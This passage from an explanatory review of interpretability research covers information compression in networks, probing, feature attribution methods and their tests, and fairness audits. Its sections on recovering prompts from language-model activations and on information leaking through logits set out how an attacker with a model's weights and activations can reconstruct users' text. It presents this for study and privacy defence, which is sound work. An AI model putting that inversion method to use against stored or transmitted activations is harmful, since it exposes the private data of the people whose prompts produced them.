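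The binned measure tracks clustering, meaning how closely a layer groups inputs of the same class. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit. This makes mutual information finite and, because noise hides small differences, sensitive to the distance between activations. In their simplest example, a single tanh unit received the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, with 3 in one class and the rest in another. During training, the four activations first moved apart and the information rose. Then the three activations of the same class merged one after another, and the information dropped each time. In a larger network, a constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters also removed the compression. Test accuracy was 98 per cent with the constraint and 97 per cent without it, which is further evidence that networks do not need compression to generalise.

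Lorenzen and colleagues calculated mutual information exactly, instead of estimating it, by training networks whose units could take only 256 values. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in tanh networks, and no hidden layer compressed in ReLU networks. The hidden layers of wider networks lost no information about the input, even at this low precision. So compression can occur without being an artifact of binning, but it is not a general feature of how deep networks learn.

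### Recovering prompts from language models

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in theory, large language models almost never lose information about a prompt, even though they turn prompts of any length into lists of numbers of fixed length. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. With probability one, the function from prompts to last-token activations is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different activations.

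The proof extends the point about the weights 1 and 1.001. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a function of the model's weights. A transformer consists of smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, which roughly means that its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ at the last token, weights that pass that token's vector through unchanged are enough. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from that position to the last token.

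Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once. It also holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step is a real-analytic function of the weights, and the researchers showed that it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so training has zero probability of moving the weights onto the colliding set.

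Some models fall outside these assumptions. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is not real-analytic, but tanh and the common alternative GELU are. If two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens will produce identical representations. Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, also breaks the smoothness the proof relies on.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the activations for about five billion pairs, counting a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. In a stricter test, they added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. This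 gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either.

These tests cover a tiny share of possible prompts, and the theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same activation. The last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000 and takes about 17 bits to specify, so a 4,000-token prompt takes about 68,000 bits, and there are more such prompts than possible activations. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and two sensible prompts may never collide in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this at finite precision.

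If every prompt leaves a unique trace, someone could in principle work backwards from the trace to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, does so for a reader who has the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer:

1. Start with the activation at the first position, which depends only on the first token.
2. Run the model on a candidate token and compare the resulting activation with the observed one.
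3. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise try another.
4. Move to the next position, put the recovered tokens in front of each new candidate, and repeat.

At worst, SIPIT tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT tolerates errors in the observed activations if they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It recovered all 50 test prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, and tried less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average.

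Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that adjusts a made-up token vector until the model's activation matches the observed one, then looks for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token excerpts from web pages, it recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent with a longer search and more candidates. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token, against 18 to 31 seconds for the variant, and recovered all 100 prompts in the comparison. The variant's advantage is that an attacker would know which reconstructions to trust, because the mismatch between the reconstructed and observed activations jumps after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated error is about ten billion times larger than in a successful run.

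Both methods use the activations at all positions. By the theorem, the last one alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a second network to rebuild the text from the last token's final activation, with training limited to about 24 hours on a modern AI chip. For three existing language models, the network correctly identified 35 to 40 per cent of the tokens in passages of 16 tokens, but only 5 to 6 per cent in passages of 512. Recovery from small models trained to predict the next token was barely better than from untrained ones. For other models of similar size, trained specifically to reproduce their input, up to 92 per cent of the tokens could be recovered from one activation.

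Nikolaou and colleagues show that an activation identifies the text that produced it. Badger accepts that language models map the texts in any realistic dataset to different activations, but measures how much of the text a particular kind of reader can extract with a given amount of resources. The two results are therefore compatible.

### Usable information

If a layer retains everything, asking whether it retains some particular property is pointless, because the answer is always yes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew this conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model, years before Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. They assumed that BERT never produces the same activation twice for different sentences or positions. Let S be a sentence, R its sequence of activations and Y a property such as the part of speech of one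 of its words. BERT computes R from S, so R cannot contain more about Y than S does. But S can also be worked out from R, so S cannot contain more than R does. It follows that

I(R; Y) = I(S; Y).

Under this measure, an activation holds exactly as much information as its sentence, so searching for grammar in BERT's activations reveals only how much grammar is in the sentences. Pimentel and colleagues called this search "nonsensical" when defined this way, and urged researchers to define how easily a reader can extract a property.

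Their own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as its fastText vector. Yet the probes extracted more from BERT in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the best probe was left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty using BERT and 0.23 bits using fastText. BERT's activations contained the information, but the probes could not extract all of it with limited training data.

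In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader into account. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied it to language models. The first step is to specify a class V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. A reader f looks at a representation R and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. The uncertainty that the best permitted reader is left with is

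H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)].

The expression in brackets is the reader's loss, which is small when f gave a high probability to the true value. E takes the average over the data, and "inf" means the lowest average that readers in V can reach or approach. *Usable information* is the amount by which seeing R reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best reader who sees nothing. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, but for any realistic reader without the key it has almost no usable information.

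The two measures also differ in the XOR network. Let V contain all linear readers, which compute a weighted sum and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid, and let Y be a XOR b.

| What the reader sees | Mutual information with a XOR b | Usable by a linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| h1, h2 and h3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| h1 alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| h2 alone | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

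The first row shows 0 bits of usable information, even though a linear classifier can label six of the eight inputs correctly. Usable information also depends on confidence, and a linear classifier loses at least as much on the other two inputs as it gains by being confident about those six. The hidden layer raises usable information from 0 to 1 bit, so this measure, unlike mutual information, can increase when a layer makes information easier to use.

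Researchers often compare a representation with a simpler baseline by subtracting one score from the other. The table shows how this can mislead. Compared with h2 as the baseline, h1 scores 0 − 0.31 = −0.31 bits and looks worse than useless. Yet a linear reader who sees both can predict XOR perfectly. Conditional probing measures what a representation R adds for a reader who already has the baseline B:

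I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

With h2 as B and h1 as R, this comes to 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 bits. In practice, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and representation together, then subtracts the first probe's score from the second's.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with twelve layers above its initial word vectors. Ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. When they used the word vectors as the baseline, they found that the information that faded was what can be learned from the word alone, such as that "table" is usually a noun. Part-of-speech information that RoBERTa derived from context remained accessible much deeper into the network. For sentiment and for the names of people and places, conditioning on the word vectors did not change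 the pattern across layers.

High accuracy from a linear probe is evidence that a layer retains a property and encodes it in a linearly readable form, although researchers need controls to check that the probe has not learned the task itself.

### What survives into the final scores

In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) examined how much information about an image remains at this step when the answer needs only one word. They gave computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects to three models that accept images, and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Then they trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene from either the residual stream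 or only the highest logits.

The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The colour and size are those of the object in the question, and the question sometimes mentions them. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better.

| What the probe reads | Colour (accuracy) | Size (accuracy) | Other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
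| Best layer of the residual stream | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Top 500 or so logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Probes recover little about the scene from the top two logits, which are for "yes" and "no". They recover the colour almost as well from the next few dozen logits as from the residual stream, and the size nearly as well from the top 500 or so. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that probes predicted attributes mentioned in the question more accurately than unmentioned ones, but recovered both well. None of this information needs to affect the yes-or-no answer.

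Many companies let customers see the top 20 logits for each token. When the researchers limited the probes to those logits, accuracy on colour fell to at most 0.48, still four times the chance level. On the two tasks where they varied the amount of training data, probes beat chance after as few as 100 queries.

### Privacy

For most purposes, knowing that a layer retains something is only a first step, but for privacy it can be all that matters. If someone steals a model's stored activations from a hospital, the harm to a patient depends on whether the thief can work out the patient's sex or diagnosis from them, regardless of whether those facts influenced the model's risk score.

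The question matters in practice because some systems treat activations as safer than text. In split inference, for example, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends only the activations to a company's server, which runs the rest. Other systems store the activations of sensitive documents for later use. With SIPIT, an attacker who has the model's weights and the activations at every position could recover the original text. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that data protection rules should treat activations like the prompts that produced them. They point out that when Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, the argument was about training data and did not address what a model computes from a user's prompt.

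Measures of retention differ in what they can show about privacy. If the mutual information between a patient's record and a stored activation were zero, even the most skilled attacker could learn nothing about the record from the activation, but in an ordinary network it is nearly always close to the maximum. Measuring usable information with a probe is more informative, but only if the probe succeeds. Recovering a diagnosis proves that the data are at risk, whereas a failure may only mean that the probe was weak. Badger's decoder recovered about one token in twenty from long passages, but a better decoder might recover more, so a hospital could not safely conclude that the rest was unrecoverable.

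Adding noise to activations is one way to make a layer actually lose information about its input. SIPIT's guarantee no longer holds once errors exceed half the distance between the closest candidates, and enough noise makes it impossible to tell different inputs apart reliably. Accuracy may fall only slightly. When Goldfeld and colleagues added modest noise to the hidden units of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the network made about 51 errors on the validation images, compared with 50 without noise. They did not test whether an attacker could still reconstruct the images.

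## Which input features drive an output

The XOR network copies c perfectly but never uses it. Measuring what the hidden layer retains cannot show that c is unused. To find that out, researchers have to change c or calculate what changing it would do to the output. This is easy with three inputs, but a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels that act in combination, so researchers cannot try every change. They therefore use *attribution* methods, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to one particular output.

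The three methods below were all in use by 2017, and the main tests of them, from 2018 to 2022, did not lead to agreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

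### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient. For a network f and an input x, feature i gets

∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes this for every input feature in a single pass.

In the XOR network at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient for c is correctly 0. The gradients for a and b are undefined because the second hidden unit switches on at a + b = 1. The output has slope 1 just below that point and slope 1 − 2 = −1 just above it. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, which gives both a and b a gradient of 1. Read literally, this means that raising b raises the output, but raising b from 0 to 1 lowers it from 1 to 0.

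Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose that f(x) is the smaller of x and 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. *Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by choosing a baseline input x′ and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

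IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so it averages 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A feature that the function does not depend on always gets a score of zero.

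The scores can depend on the choice of baseline. In the XOR network, an all-zeros baseline differs from the input (1, 0, 1) only in a and c, and gives a, b and c scores of 1, 0 and 0. An all-ones baseline, where the output is also 0, differs from the input only in b, and gives scores of 0, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores are complete, but each misses one of the two features that drive the output, since flipping either a or b would flip it. In photographs, the customary all-black baseline likewise gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network depends on it.

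### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. The players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. Since this depends on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For n players,

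φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of players who joined before i, and v(S) is what the players in S can win without the others.

To apply this to a network, researchers treat features as players and the output as the winnings. They must also define v(S), because a network with three inputs cannot run on two. They usually fix the features in S at their actual values and average the output over possible values of the rest. SHAP, a widely used software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, works this way.

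For the XOR network at (1, 0, 1), suppose first that the three bits are independent. With no bits known, the average output is 1/2. Learning any one bit alone leaves it at 1/2, and only learning both a and b raises it to 1. Whichever of the two is learned second therefore gets the full 1/2. Each comes second in half of the orders, so a and b get 1/4 each and c gets 0. These credits add up to 1/2, the difference between the actual output and the average.

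Now suppose that c always copies a in the data. There are two ways to fill in the missing features. *Marginal* averaging draws them from the data without regard to the known features. *Conditional* averaging uses only cases that match the known features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] (marginal)

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] (conditional)

| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
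| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1/2 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when b and c are known. Under conditional averaging, knowing that c is 1 reveals that a is 1, which determines the output. In the order b, c, a, the credit of 1/2 therefore now goes to c. Of the six orders, a gets the credit in one (b, a, c), c in one, and b in the other four, so the Shapley values are 1/12 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/12 for c. The weight on c is still zero, so changing c still has no effect on the output. Marginal averaging gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0, as before.

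### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal averaging is correct. Their example is a function that returns its first bit and ignores its second, applied to data in which the two bits are always equal. Conditional averaging divides the credit equally between the two bits.

Janzing and colleagues use a causal argument that separates the real features of a person or object from the numbers typed into the algorithm. Whatever the causal relations among the real features, the typed numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. The average output after such a change is the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues also explain how Shapley values can credit an unused feature despite the guarantee that a useless player gets nothing. The guarantee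 applies to the game v, and under conditional averaging the second bit is useful in that game, although the function ignores it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal averaging is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional averaging is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. In one of their examples, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size in a survey of 25,535 people. Conditional averaging also credited body mass index, although the model did not use it.

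Two experiments support their case, but both are weaker than they look. Using data from a lending site, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. That ranking was almost certain to do better, because in a linear model the marginal score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average.

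In the other experiment, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and none on the others. Conditional averaging found more of the 40 genes than marginal averaging did, because it assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had left out. But marginal averaging did about as well once the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

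Anupam Datta and colleagues also support marginal averaging, as do Sundararajan and Amir Najmi. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones. Kjersti Aas, Christopher Frye and their colleagues developed better ways to calculate the conditional version. It helps to check which definition a paper uses, since even recent work matches some researchers with the wrong one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, lists Aas and Frye under marginal averaging and Datta under conditional averaging.

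The main objection to marginal averaging, which Frye and colleagues raised, is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. If c always copies a, no real case has a = 1 and c = 0. In medical records, the method might combine one patient's pregnancy with another patient's prostate cancer. Training never constrained what a network does with such inputs, so the scores may depend on behaviour that will never matter.

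Janzing and colleagues are nevertheless right about what drives an output, because changing c never changes the output. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend the marginal version for most attempts to explain a model. Conditional averaging suits a scientist who wants to learn about genes rather than about a particular model of them. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) likewise recommends conditional sampling for learning about the world.

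### Randomising the weights

Nobody knows the right scores for a large network, so researchers can't check them by hand as they can in the XOR network. They have instead looked for tests that a sound method should pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the attribution maps before and after.

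Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. This method discards negative values at each ReLU when calculating gradients, and it produces crisp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. An earlier theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues suggested that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. If so, its maps show more about what the photograph contains than about what drives the output.

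Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's top layers, the correlation between the old and new scores dropped to zero almost at once, but only if they took the signs of the scores into account. The map still showed the outline of a bird long after the network could no longer recognise birds, partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the input.

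In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero looks like, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant.

Later researchers questioned what failing these tests proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Passing proves even less, since meaningless scores made by scrambling the weights would change with the weights and so pass.

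### Removing features and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the network's accuracy falls. However, a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, and this can also lower accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

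They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. If a method identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should cause a large drop in accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90 per cent of pixels from photographs of food (Food 101) and birds (Birdsnap).

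| How the pixels to remove were chosen | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The methods in the last three rows start from gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than picking pixels at random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better.

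The objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a different network from the one being explained. Suppose again that c always copies a. The XOR network depends on a, but a network retrained without a can use c instead and make no mistakes, so ROAR would rate a as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features can hide each other's importance in this way, and recommended removing features in several stages to find the point where the last copy disappears. That helps, but the test still measures how much information the remaining pixels contain about the label, which is a property of the data.

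The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If an attribution method removes bird-shaped regions from pictures of birds, a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results. They proposed a variant, ROAD, that fills the holes less conspicuously and needs no retraining.

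Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method can easily score well without using any information about the network. On another set of bird photographs, removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random left the retrained accuracy at 62 per cent, but removing one random rectangle of the same total area cut it to 5 per cent, although neither choice depends on the network. By the data processing inequality, blurring the maps from existing attribution methods cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed regions may explain some of these methods' large advantage.

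### What an attribution score cannot establish

These tests compare methods with one another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what anyone can infer from the scores of any complete and linear method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

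A user typically wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed a little. Would a higher income improve this applicant's chances? The theorem covers any yes-or-no test that a user might base on the scores. Its sensitivity is the share of cases it catches when the answer is yes, and its specificity is the share it clears when the answer is no, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. For complete and linear methods,

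specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

One feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the baseline is an income of zero, where the model's score is 0. An applicant earns 50,000 and gets a score of 0.5. By completeness, the attribution to income is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. In one possible model, the score rises steadily with income, so earning more would raise the applicant's score. In another, the score climbs to 0.6 at 40,000 and then falls, passing through 0.5 at 50,000, so earning more would lower it. The attribution is 0.5 in both cases, because completeness makes it depend only on the scores at 50,000 and at the distant baseline of zero. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

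The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this requirement. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

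The networks in a worst-case proof may not resemble trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed features by up to 10 per cent of their range, measured how the output responded, and checked whether each method's scores predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

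*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both properties. The theorem shows that scores with both properties cannot, on their own, guarantee conclusions about the model's local behaviour.

For sufficiently small changes in a feature, a user can still rely on the gradient wherever it exists. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times with different values of the feature. Suppose that the output can change no faster than the feature does, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random try then has at least a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect, so five tries have at least a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). The number of runs needed grows quickly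 when features may act together. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, the chance per try falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in ten thousand, and the user needs roughly 20,000 runs.

### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

The same ideas apply when a language model answers a question from documents in its prompt. Each sentence or passage is a feature, and the output is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Deleting a passage usually leaves ordinary text, whereas removing part of a photograph leaves a hole.

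Suppose that someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". With no passages, the probability of this answer is 0.1. Consider two cases:

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with one passage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop when one passage is deleted | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.4 | 0.4 |

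In the left-hand column, both passages state the date. In the right-hand column, one gives the year work began and the other gives how long it took. Deleting one passage at a time suggests that neither matters in the first case and that both are crucial in the second. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although the model needs only one of the passages in the first case and needs both in the second.

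A user can check whether such scores are faithful by using them to predict the effect of deleting a passage, then deleting it and comparing the result. If the Shapley values added up like weights, deleting one passage would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5. Instead, the probability stays at 0.9 in the first case, where the passages are redundant, and falls to 0.1 in the second, where the output depends on having both. No single score per passage can describe both redundancy and dependence, so a user who needs to know how the passages interact has to test deletions in combination.

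A passage can also support an answer without driving it. If the model had learned the bridge's date in training, the probability would be 0.9 even with no passages, and every score would be zero. The passage the model cited would still contain the right date.

### Measuring driving features in bits

Attribution scores are in the units of the output, such as probability. The distributed information bottleneck expresses the importance of features in bits instead. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, used it to interpret predictions from tables of data. The ordinary information bottleneck compresses the whole input into one representation. The distributed version compresses each feature Xᵢ separately into its own Tᵢ, and a model of any complexity then predicts Y from the compressed features together. In the notation of the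 ordinary version, the aim is to minimise

I(X₁; T₁) + … + I(Xₙ; Tₙ) − β·I(T₁, …, Tₙ; Y).

When Y is a XOR b and the bits are independent, predicting Y perfectly requires one bit from a, one from b and none from c. Using both bits scores 2 − β and ignoring all the features scores 0, so the features become worth using once β exceeds 2. The ordinary bottleneck needed only β greater than 1, because it compressed a and b together and could keep just the one bit a XOR b. Here each feature is compressed separately, so both bits must be kept.

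Raising β step by step produces a series of models, each using more information than the last, and the order in which features enter shows their relevance. The method can also show which differences within a feature matter. For example, when predicting a disease, most of the useful information about age might be whether a patient is over 65.

These bits describe what a predictor needs, not what an existing network uses. If c always copies a, the method can take its bit from c just as well as from a. Conditional averaging is similar in this respect, and explaining a particular network still requires changing that network's inputs.

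### Auditing for discrimination

A complaint that a bank's model treats men and women differently is about which features drive its decisions, not what can be inferred from its activations about each applicant's sex. When sex is an input, the most direct test is to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' result, an attribution score near zero is a poor substitute for that test.

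Related features make it harder to tell which inputs drive an output. Suppose the XOR network decides on loans, with 1 meaning approval. Let a be the title on the form (1 for Ms, 0 for Mr), b be housing status (1 for renters, 0 for home owners), and c be the applicant's sex (1 for women), which always matches the title. Changing c alone never changes a decision, and the approval rate is 50 per cent for both sexes, so the model passes two obvious checks. Yet among home owners it approves every woman and no man, and among renters it approves every man and no woman.

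Testing a, the applicant's title, reveals the problem because changing it reverses the decision. The auditor also needs to know that title stands in for sex, which is a fact about the applicants and not about the network. Conditional Shapley values give some credit to c, the sex column, and Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect this kind of hidden dependence. But these values could lead an auditor to report falsely that the network reads the sex column. Chen and colleagues also point out that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with sex, can find the stand-ins.

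An audit of one model may not apply to its replacement. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, whose correlation is often 0.7 to 0.85. When a lender retrains the model with different random starting conditions, SHAP may rank income first about half of the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found such instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable.

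They conclude that audits based on SHAP are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. This is too strong for an audit of one deployed model. If that model relies on income, a rejected applicant has a right to know that, even if another training run would have relied on the debt ratio. The conclusion does hold when a lender audits one model and then vouches for every later version. The auditor then has to repeat the tests on each new model.

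## Which internal features drive an output

Changing the inputs shows which of them drive an output, but not which parts of the network they act through. Suppose a language model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The answer depends on the word "Dallas" in both cases, so researchers intervene on activations inside the model to tell them apart.

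### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component, such as a unit or an attention head, by overwriting its activation during inference. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes the component's average activation over a dataset, and resampling writes the activation it has on another input.

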